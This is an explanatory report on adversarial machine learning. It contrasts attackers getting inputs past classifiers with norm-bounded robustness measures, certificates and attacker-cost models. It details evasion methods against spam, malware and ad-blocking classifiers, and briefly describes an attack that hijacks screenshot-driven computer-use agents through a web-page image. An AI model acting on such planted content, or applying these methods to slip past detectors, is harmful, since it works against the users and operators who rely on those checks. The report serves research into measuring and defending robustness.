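# Evasion success and norm-bounded adversarial robustness

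## Two meanings of a successful attack on a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as mail into spam and legitimate, files into malicious and harmless, or photographs into cats, dogs and other subjects. Many classifiers face people who want them to make mistakes. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies these attacks, use two different tests of whether a classifier withstands them. One is whether an attacker can get what they want past the classifier, and the other is whether its answers stay correct when somebody changes the test inputs by less than a fixed distance.

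A toy spam filter shows how the two meanings differ. Suppose the filter counts sales words ("discount", "buy") and office words ("meeting", "agenda"). A message's score is twice its number of sales words minus its number of office words, and the filter blocks anything that scores above 3. An advertisement with four sales words and no office words scores 8, so the filter blocks it. If each count can change by at most one, the lowest possible score is 5, from three sales words and one office word. No change of that size gets the advertisement through, so the filter passes the distance test on this message.

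The spammer, though, has no reason to keep the change small. Pasting six office words under the advertisement lowers the message's score to 2, so the message arrives and the customer reads the same sales pitch as before.

The filter can also fail the distance test without any spammer gaining. A shop's legitimate receipt with two sales words and one office word scores 3 and gets through. One more sales word raises the score to 5, and the filter blocks it. This is an error on a slightly changed input and an annoyance for the shop, but it isn't an attack.

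### The parts of an attack

The filter's only input is a pair of numbers computed from the message, which is (4, 0) for the advertisement. Such a list of numbers is called a feature vector. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines a classifier as a function from feature vectors to 0 or 1, where 1 means malicious. The toy filter is a linear classifier, which means it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classification changes. For the toy filter, it is a straight line in a plane. For a neural network that classifies images, it is a curved surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which is too many dimensions to draw.

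Whether an attack on a classifier matters depends on who is attacking. A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, possible actions and resources. A spammer wants to make a sale, so every message they send must still contain a readable advertisement. That advertisement is the payload, which is whatever an input must still contain or do for the attacker to gain. For a malware author, the payload is code that still runs.

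An attack may also have a starting point, the unmodified input it begins from. In the distance test, the tester supplies this input, usually from a test set. A real attacker may have a particular message to send, or may simply write a new advertisement that avoids every listed word. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, credit earlier work on spam by Barreno and colleagues with the distinction between a spammer who wants to get a particular message through the filter and one who wants to get any message through. The distance test has no obvious way to describe the second spammer, who has no original message to measure distance from.

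Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes only a limited number of times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls everything in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box attacks are still worth studying because they test a system against the strongest adversary it could face.

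The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. If attackers settle on a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model on them. Most research on small changes to images assumes the order that is harder for the defender, who has to commit to a model before the attacker chooses a method.

### Measuring the size of a change

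"Less than a fixed distance" has no definite meaning without a way to measure distance. The measure is usually a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. For example, the spammer can disguise the advertisement at (4, 0) by adding six office words, a change of (0, 6), or by deleting three sales words and adding four office words, a change of (−3, 4). Both changes get the advertisement past the filter.

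| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0, 6) | Size of (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many of the numbers changed | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 6 | 7 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance, here √(3² + 4²) for the last column | 6 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 6 | 4 |

(ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves its ℓ0 size the same, but researchers treat it as one.) Pasting is a smaller change than editing in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but a larger one in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The inputs within a distance ε of a given input form a norm ball, and ε is the perturbation budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, the edited advertisement lies just inside the ball around the original and the pasted one lies outside it. A customer would probably consider the pasted one closer to the original, because pasting leaves the sales pitch whole and editing removes most of it.

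### From spam filters to image classifiers

The security line of work began with spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observed that spammers fooled filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and that filter makers kept rebuilding their filters by hand in response. The paper modelled this as a game in which each change to a message costs the spammer something, and a delivered advertisement earns more than a blocked one. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. If delivery is worth 4 and the lowest-cost disguise costs 5, the spammer leaves the message unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to compute the spammer's best move against one common kind of filter, and then how to build a filter that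 anticipates it.

Their spammer knew the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. *Adversarial Learning* instead gives the attacker black-box access, one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. If the filter is linear and its features are continuous, the attacker changes the blocked message one feature at a time to match the one that passed, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have some weight. The attacker adjusts it in smaller and smaller steps to find the decision boundary, then measures how far each other feature has to move from there to change the verdict. This reveals the features' relative weights. The attacker then returns to the ideal sales message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost, and that the number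 of queries stays manageable as the number of features grows. For features that are either present or absent and all cost the same to change, they proved a weaker guarantee, that the attacker can evade the filter at no more than twice the lowest cost.

*Adversarial Learning* also uses a distance. Its cost is a weighted sum of the changes to the attacker's ideal message, which is closely related to the ℓ1 norm, but the weights represent lost sales. In the toy filter, either deleting three sales words or adding six office words brings the score to 2. Deletion changes fewer words, but if each deleted sales word costs the spammer three times as much as each added office word, deletion costs 9 and addition costs 6, so the spammer adds words.

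In 2006 Barreno and colleagues, in *Can machine learning be secure?*, took up the general question and set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. The next step matters most for the vocabulary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the conference version dates from 2013), wrote the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x}\ \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

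Here x⁰ is the malicious input the attacker starts from, d is a distance that may not exceed d_max, and ĝ is the classifier's score or the attacker's estimate of it, with high values meaning malicious. The attacker takes small steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the algorithm moves the point back to the region's edge. Biggio and colleagues sought the lowest score they could reach, because a defender can shift the threshold slightly to stop an input that barely crosses the boundary.

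They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The features were counts of keywords that mark the objects inside a file. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so they only allowed the counts to increase, and d_max was the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add. They set the detectors to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files and raised d_max from 0 to 50. Linear detectors almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. An attacker who did not have the detector, but trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by querying it, did only slightly worse.

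Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but much of that apparent strength came from a weakness in the attack. The attack followed the slope of the network's score, which was nearly flat far from the boundary, so it stopped there. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, the attack could continue, and evasion rose markedly.

The machine-learning research began with a puzzle about neural networks, not with an attacker who had a goal. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were typically invisible to people. They called the results adversarial examples, a name still in use. In the university lecture notes *CY 7790,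 Lecture 5* (2021), Severi and Oprea compare the two 2013 papers, noting that Biggio and colleagues only had to keep the change within a limit, while Szegedy and colleagues tried to make it as small as possible. In the image experiments, a change too small for anyone to see could not alter the correct label, so any new label was an error and nobody had to recheck the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) replaced the slow optimisation with a single step, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that most increases the model's error. They proposed training models on the resulting images with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues (2017) took many such steps, returning to the ball of permitted changes after each one, and used this stronger attack for training. Their attack algorithm is very close to the one Biggio and colleagues had run on PDF files. By then,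 testers chose ε in advance and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classified correctly under the worst change of that size.

Both lines of work use distances, balls and downhill searches, but the limit on the attacker's changes stands for something different in each. Dalvi's spammer stops when further changes cost more than the sale brings in. Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost, and they raised the limit step by step to see how quickly detection got worse. In the work on images, the limit mostly stands for what a person would fail to notice, which is a sensible way to keep the label fixed. But this limit may not describe any actual attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, complained that a "torrent of work" had equated robustness to restricted changes with security without settling whether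 it does.

### What "evasion" means

The terminology does not reliably separate the two meanings. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first ten years, describes evasion as manipulating input data to get past a trained classifier at test time, and does not mention distance in that description. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) opens with nearly the same description and gives malware that escapes detection as an example, but its formal definition a few lines later has the attacker look for a change of bounded norm. Its attack success rate counts a success only when the input is misclassified and lies within ε of the original. The spammer who pasted in six words would score zero on that measure at ε = 1, even though the advertisement reached the customer's inbox.

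NIST's taxonomy also shifts between the two meanings. It describes an evasion attack as generating adversarial examples, "often with only minimal perturbation". But its section on real-world evasion covers people who wore masks or wigs to fool face recognition and claim unemployment benefits, and a wig is not a minimal perturbation of a face. The glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that causes an error, without limiting the modification, and has no entry for evasion.

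The meaning of "adversarial example" has also changed. Gilmer and colleagues follow Goodfellow in preferring a broad sense that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. They note that in much of the literature, the term refers only to a slightly changed version of an input the model had handled correctly. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) keep the broad sense and call an adversarial example "grounded" when the attacker made it from a harmless sample.

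In this report, evasion means getting an input past a classifier, or the system around it, by any feasible means while still achieving the attacker's goal. A system has evasion resistance if no input within the attacker's means and budget both gets past it and achieves that goal. Norm-bounded robustness means that a model's prediction stays correct however an input is changed, as long as the change is no larger than a fixed size in a chosen norm. An attack restricted to a norm ball is a norm-bounded attack, regardless of its name. It counts as evasion only if the input it produces also achieves the attacker's goal.

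## What norm-bounded robustness measures

Researchers usually report norm-bounded robustness as a single number, robust accuracy. For a classifier f, a perturbation budget ε and a chosen norm, it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

Here p is the data distribution, the source of the training and test examples. Robust accuracy is the probability that, for an input x with true label y drawn from p, the classifier outputs y on x and on every input within ε of x. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, also called clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues use the complement, the probability that a random input lies within ε of a misclassified one.

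The toy spam filter is simple enough to compute this exactly. Its weights are 2 and −1, so changing each count by at most ε moves the score by at most 3ε. Take a test set of four messages:

| Message | Sales, office words | Score | Correct verdict | Largest whole ε (ℓ∞) at which the verdict always holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long advertisement | (4, 0) | 8 | block | 1 |
| Short advertisement | (2, 0) | 4 | block | 0 |
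| Shop receipt | (2, 1) | 3 | deliver | 0 |
| Note about a meeting | (0, 3) | −3 | deliver | 2 |

The filter classifies all four messages correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. Its robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 1, 25% at a budget of 2, and 0% at a budget of 3.

### The starting point, the average and the label

In norm-bounded testing, the tester draws the starting point from the data and the attacker chooses only the change to it, so "worst case" applies only to the change. Gilmer and colleagues stress that robust accuracy is an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst-case guarantee. Two image classifiers can both have 75% robust accuracy even if one fails on scattered images and the other fails on every picture of a stop sign.

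Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that a real attacker can search for one input that causes a mistake and then send it every time. Such an attacker doesn't need to do well on average, but robust accuracy counts the repeated input only once, among thousands of others.

The formula also compares every answer in the ball with y, the label of the original input. This assumes that small changes don't alter the true class, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes. The assumption is false when the budget is large enough. At ε = 4, the ball around the long advertisement includes a message with no sales words and four office words. That message isn't an advertisement, so a filter is right to deliver it, but doing so counts as an error under the formula.

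How soon the assumption fails depends on the norm. Goodfellow illustrates this with handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In ℓ2, the closest pair of different digits is a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 but leaves it a 4. An ℓ2 ball wide enough to include such noise can therefore also include a different digit. In ℓ∞, the noise measures 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each pixel, so the attacker can't erase or draw a stroke by concentrating the change on a few pixels.

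### Why researchers adopted it

The fixed label is also the measure's main advantage. Scoring a classifier on inputs outside the test set requires correct labels for those inputs. For photographs, only people can supply these labels, and paying them to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow's solution is to assign a test image's label to nearby points, so a computer can score any number of altered images without more human labeling.

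Given this rationale, Goodfellow would make ε as large as possible while the class stays the same, because a larger ball tests the classifier on more of the input space. He calls it a common misconception that ε should be tiny because the limit stands for what people fail to notice. If every possible input could be labeled, the ideal test would use no ball at all.

A fixed norm and budget also make results comparable. Two laboratories that test on the same images at the same ε measure the same quantity, and either can refute the other's claim. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a condition of doing science. If a defence's inventors claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, an attack that succeeds with a change of size 1.4 refutes the claim. An attack that succeeds with a change measured in another norm may be useful to know about, but the claim doesn't cover it.

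Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for evaluating a model's robustness. The first is security, when someone could benefit from the model's mistakes. The second is to estimate how badly a model could behave in an unpredictable environment. Random testing is poor at this. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Searching for failures can work much better. The third reason is to compare machines with people, since changes that hardly affect a person's judgement can reduce an otherwise excellent classifier to guessing.

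The last two reasons apply even without an attacker, so a stylised limit on the changes does little harm to them. The measure's relevance to security, however, depends on whether real attackers stay inside the ball. Goodfellow, who helped popularise the measure, presents the norm ball in his lecture as a "toy game" and the fruit fly of the field, something to study because it is clear and difficult. He writes that such games are "primarily tools for basic research, and not models of real-world security scenarios".

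### Attacks give an upper bound

For the toy filter, the worst change is obvious from the weights, but Gilmer and colleagues note that computing a neural network's robustness to norm-bounded changes is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, so researchers estimate robustness by attacking the model.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step search inside the ball that Madry and colleagues used in 2017. Finding a misclassified image shows that the model is not robust at that starting point. But the search can miss misclassified images that exist, so the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

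The bound can be very loose. Suppose a tester attacks the toy filter with a budget of 2 but only tries adding office words. The short advertisement gets past the filter, and the filter still classifies the other three messages correctly, so the tester reports 75% when the true figure is 25%.

Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye, in a series of papers, showed to be less robust than originally reported. These defences fell short on the field's own measure, regardless of whether that measure suited a real attacker. A frequent cause is gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the slope that the attack follows without correcting the model's mistakes. The flat slopes that stalled Biggio and colleagues' search were a naturally occurring version of the same problem.

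One warning sign is higher reported robustness against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. An attacker who knows the whole model can always ignore that knowledge and do what a less informed attacker does. If the informed attacker does worse, the test is flawed.

A partial remedy is to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, the most widely used package, runs four in sequence and needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses it to rank its entries. In late 2020, the leaderboard listed four defences with clean accuracy of 89% or more but robust accuracy below 2%, compared with 0.00% for an undefended model. Two of the four defences had appeared at leading conferences.

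Even a good collection of attacks leaves an unknown gap between its result and the true worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested its own collections of attacks on 13 defences. In ℓ2, these collections matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, using 4,000 model queries per image compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack.

Measured robustness also depends on the software used to run the attack. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close each came to the best result found by any attack in their study. One version of PGD reached 90.9% of the best possible score on small photographs when they ran it from one library, and 26% when they ran it from another. A tester who picked the weaker implementation would have overestimated the model's robustness. *RobustBench* (2021), the leaderboard's accompanying paper, invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored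 to particular defences, because developers may otherwise build models that resist only AutoAttack.

### The RobustBench standings

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results for 186 models in July 2026 and compared them with those of undefended models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

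| Images and budget | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best robust model | Best clean accuracy, undefended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

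Amini and colleagues published the four best robust models in 2024, and the leaderboard's newest model is also from that year. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the best score in late 2020 was 65.87%, and Madry and colleagues' model scored 44.04%. Scores have improved, but slowly, and the current leader still gets about 6 of every 100 test images wrong with no attack and about 18 more wrong under AutoAttack.

Making a model robust lowers its ordinary accuracy, though by less than the table suggests, because the best undefended models often have different designs. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. Whether a defence is worth this loss depends on how often attacks occur. For one 2018 defence on ImageNet, Goodfellow calculated that the defended model would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supplied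 about 7.1% or more of the inputs. The calculation used accuracy under a particular attack, so the true threshold is uncertain.

The rankings also depend on the budget. In the toy example, robust accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, 25% and zero as ε grew. Another filter might start lower but fall more slowly, and so overtake the first at larger ε. Scionis and colleagues found that such crossings are common. When they moved ε away from RobustBench's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking. They recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. A model that leads at 8/255 may not lead at other budgets, although most readers will assume it does if it is called "most robust".

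### Certificates give a lower bound

A certificate is a proof that the prediction cannot change within some distance of an input, called the certified radius. If the certified radius is at least ε and the prediction is correct, the input counts towards robust accuracy regardless of future attacks. The share of test inputs that meet both conditions is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so the true value lies between this share and the accuracy under the best attack tried.

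One way to obtain a certificate is to bound the model's output over the whole ball. For the long advertisement at ε = 1, the number of sales words lies between 3 and 5 and the number of office words between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 5 and 10. Every score in that range is above 3, so the filter blocks every message in the ball. Interval bound propagation does the same arithmetic through each layer of a neural network. The intervals tend to be wider than necessary, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an error exists. According to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, such methods also constrain the network's design and training, and they take too much time and memory to be practical for complex models.

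Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The answer is the class that comes up most often. This voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it and not to the network underneath. Its certified radius in ℓ2 is

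$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where p₁ is the probability of the most common class under the noise, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ = 0.5, there are two classes, and the leading class wins 90% of the votes. The other class then has 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28,

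$$r\approx\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

The number comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 10% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64. Moving the input 0.64 straight toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. A flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move is the worst case, so for any other shape that gives 90% of the votes, the attacker has to move at least as far.

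The defender can only estimate the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the method uses a cautious lower estimate for p₁ and an upper one for p₂. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. If the sample only establishes that the leading class has at least 88% of the votes, the radius falls to about 0.59. For a given vote, more noise increases the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which shrinks the leading class's margin.

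A certificate in one norm may cover very little in another. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 change of 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by about 0.0116, or 3/255. By the conversion that Cullen and colleagues give, this is the largest ℓ∞ change that an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.64 covers. RobustBench's test allows a larger ℓ∞ change of 8/255, which amounts to an ℓ2 change of about 1.74 if the attacker changes every number by the full amount.

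### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, though papers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions can agree on a labelled test set, because the tester knows which predictions are correct. But a deployed model receives inputs without labels, and an attacker may already have altered them. In that case, the nearest change of class could restore the correct prediction.

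A large radius can be misleading, as the toy filter shows. Suppose the spammer pastes twenty office words under the long advertisement. The message moves to (4, 20) and scores −12, so the filter delivers it. Changing each count by up to 5 raises the score to 3 at most, which is still low enough for delivery. The disguised advertisement therefore has a certified radius of 5, while the original had a radius of 1, so an operator who took the radius as a sign of safety would trust the disguised message more.

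Cullen and colleagues make the point with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class with an expectation of 0.75. Every input receives a certificate, but the certificates contain no useful information about the inputs. They concede that successful attacks may tend to have smaller radii, because these attacks often lie near a decision boundary, but call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. They also warn that certificates can show an attacker where not to search, and recommend restricting access to them.

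They go further and argue that certificates may amount to "security theater", because users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They accept, up to a point, the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement. Their worry is a prediction about how people behave, whereas the argument about labels follows from the mathematics and holds however carefully people use certificates.

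A certificate still provides a narrow but useful guarantee. If a model receives an input with a certified radius of at least ε, and the attacker can't have changed the original by more than ε in the same norm, then the original lies inside the certified ball and the model would have given it the same answer. The attacker's change therefore didn't affect the prediction, although the prediction may have been wrong from the start. The certificate for the disguised advertisement is also valid, but it covers changes of up to 5 and the spammer made a change of 20, so it gives the operator no assurance that the filter would have delivered the original.

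## What counts as successful evasion

The disguised advertisement with twenty office words is a successful evasion, however far the spammer moved it from the original. To define evasion formally, let A be the attacker's action space (every input they are able to submit), let a(x) be what it costs them to produce and send an input x, and let B be their budget. Evasion is possible when

$$\exists\,x\in A:\quad a(x)\le B,\quad \mathrm{pass}(x),\quad \mathrm{goal}(x)$$

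Evasion succeeds when at least one input is within the attacker's means, gets past the system and gives the attacker what they want. A system has evasion resistance when no such input exists.

The definition of successful evasion does not include the test input, label, change δ or norm from the formula for robust accuracy. A spammer who writes a new advertisement without any of the listed words gives the toy filter the vector (0, 0), which scores 0 and passes. This counts as evasion even though there was no earlier message to change. Distance matters only when the attacker's situation makes it matter, and then it belongs in A or in a(x).

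Getting past a system is harder than fooling the model inside it. *AgentHijack* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The user gives the agent a harmless task, and an attacker who controls one image region on a web page tries to make the agent end by taking a harmful action. The attack counts as an end-to-end success only if the model produces the harmful action, the surrounding software parses it as a command, and a final check confirms that the computer is in the state the attacker wanted.

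An attacker can also cause the error they planned and gain nothing. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. People can review the photographs, so the misreading only guarantees that someone will review them. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a cheque altered to make a cash machine read a larger amount. If a bank teller examines the image and it doesn't match the transaction, the bank will just reverse the payment sooner.

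*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had presented as real-world, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It discounts some of them, for example because the attack would not meet a realistic attacker's goals, or because academics carried it out and it is unclear who else would want to.

### Five action spaces

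Whether evasion is possible depends heavily on A. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five groups by what they are free to submit.

| Action space | Starting point | What the input must satisfy | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | given to the attacker | nobody can tell it from the original | none found in 2018 |
| Content-preserving change | given to the attacker | it keeps the original's content | pirated boxing match |
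| Non-suspicious input | attacker's choice, or none | it looks real to a person | banned visitor passing guards |
| Content-constrained input | attacker's choice, or none | it carries the payload | image spam |
| Unconstrained input | attacker's choice, or none | nothing | stolen phone |

A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while the platform's software looks for streams that match the copyrighted broadcast. The starting point is fixed because the viewers want to see this particular match. But they also want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping, a large border or a picture filmed off a television screen, and pirates do use such tricks. The change can be as obvious as the pirate likes, as long as people can still enjoy the fight.

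In the third case, several people are on a list of faces banned from an area, and they want to get any one of them inside. Cameras search for the listed faces, and guards who don't know the faces watch for suspicious behaviour. A disguise works if the cameras don't match the wearer to a listed face and the wearer still looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. The disguise's distance from the wearer's own face doesn't matter, because the guards never see that face.

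Image spam puts the advertisement into a picture attached to an email. The spammer composes the picture from scratch to avoid detection, so there is no original picture. The customer must still be able to read the advertisement. Malware belongs in the same group because its author can submit any program that still works as intended.

A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition has even more freedom. No guard is watching and no customer has to read anything, so the thief can use anything the phone accepts. The thief must still present something physical to the camera, which Gilmer and colleagues treat as a separate restriction that can apply to any of the five groups. They cite a successful attack on the iPhone X, which checks both a depth map and an ordinary image of the face.

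Which group an attack falls into depends on the surroundings. Without guards, the banned visitors face only the physical constraint. Gilmer and colleagues also consider an attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant inside an innocent-sounding advertisement. The sound has to be unsuspicious only if somebody is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. If the device does confirm it, disguising the sound gains the attacker little.

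Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) announced a contest for the least restricted case. The goal was a classifier that makes no confident mistakes even when an adversary can submit any input. This standard is much closer to evasion resistance than an average over test images. The contest was to begin once entrants had conclusively solved a set of warm-up attacks, and the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still describes the warm-up as under way.

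### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to make changed inputs indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling example. Subtle changes would help many attackers, because they make an attack easier to deny and might let the attacker use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one, or by starting from a different input.

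Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues replied directly the same year in *AdVersarial* (2018). They studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by how they look on the page, and called them "a perfect example" of the threat model that Gilmer and colleagues had questioned. The attackers are website publishers and advertising networks. A network has a particular campaign to run, so it can't keep drawing new advertisements until one gets through. It also wants readers to notice nothing odd. Because the ad-blocker runs in the reader's browser, the network can download it and study it at leisure.

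Tramèr and colleagues tested attacks on seven ad classifiers, using material from ten news sites. Changes of at most 2/255 or 4/255 per colour value always evaded the three classifiers that examined individual frames of a page. Against a detector that examined screenshots of whole pages, an advertising network limited to one fixed pattern for all its advertisements on the BBC's site succeeded 95% of the time.

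This is a good example of an attacker with a fixed starting point and full knowledge of the classifier. It is a less convincing example of a case where the change must be invisible. Tramèr and colleagues describe a small norm as sufficient for readers not to notice the change, but it isn't necessary. A thin coloured border that readers ignored would presumably work just as well for the network.

One of their own attacks also had to leave the norm ball, even though this attacker has better reasons for subtlety than any in the 2018 list. A classifier in the study recognises the logo that marks advertisements by reducing each image to a coarse fingerprint, which small pixel changes don't affect. The attack defeated it every time by adding up to three empty rows or columns. The logo looks much the same to a reader, but shifting an image's contents can change many pixel values by a lot.

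In a 2024 review of the field, Fenaux and Kerschbaum wrote that the complaint about abstract scenarios with no direct link to a security problem "still partially holds up to this day". They also saw a shift towards more realistic attacks, including some on non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

### The attacker's cost

The definition of evasion asks whether a working input fits the budget, so the useful number is the price of the cheapest one. Lowd and Meek call this the minimal adversarial cost. For a classifier c that outputs 0 on inputs it lets through, it is

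$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

If inputs without a payload count as infinitely expensive, the classifier resists evasion exactly when this minimum is above B.

In the earlier example of the long advertisement at (4, 0), let each deleted sales word cost the spammer 3 and each added office word cost 1. The filter delivers anything that scores 3 or less. Adding five office words lowers the score from 8 to 3 at a cost of 5, and no other combination costs less. If the defender stops counting office words after the second, adding words is no longer enough, and the lowest-cost disguise becomes two deletions and one addition, at a cost of 7. A spammer who values delivery at 6 would therefore attack the old filter but not the new one.

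The function a(x) can assign any cost to any input, so it doesn't have to be defined relative to a starting input. If every input has the same cost, the attacker can send any input that has already passed the classifier. Lowd and Meek's weighted sum does measure changes from a base message, but the spammer chooses that message.

The experiment used two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker started with one spam message and one legitimate message, and each word added or disguised counted as one change.

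| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |

These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict. Over half of the remaining runs came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst came within 50%. The larger vocabulary produced lower-cost disguises but took about ten times as many queries. Lowd and Meek's cost function covers only the final message and omits the resources a real spammer would spend on the search.

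Later work made the search more general. To evade a filter with continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker first learned the filter's weights. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) points out that such reverse engineering is generally an inefficient way to evade a classifier, and that an attacker needs only one input whose cost is close to the minimum.

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) measures a model's security by the minimal cost, using a detector of automated Twitter accounts as its example. It computes a separate minimum for each initial example, so an attacker with many accounts to choose from would need to meet only the lowest of these minima. As with robust accuracy, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum, while a claim of security requires a lower bound.

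### The knocked-over stop sign

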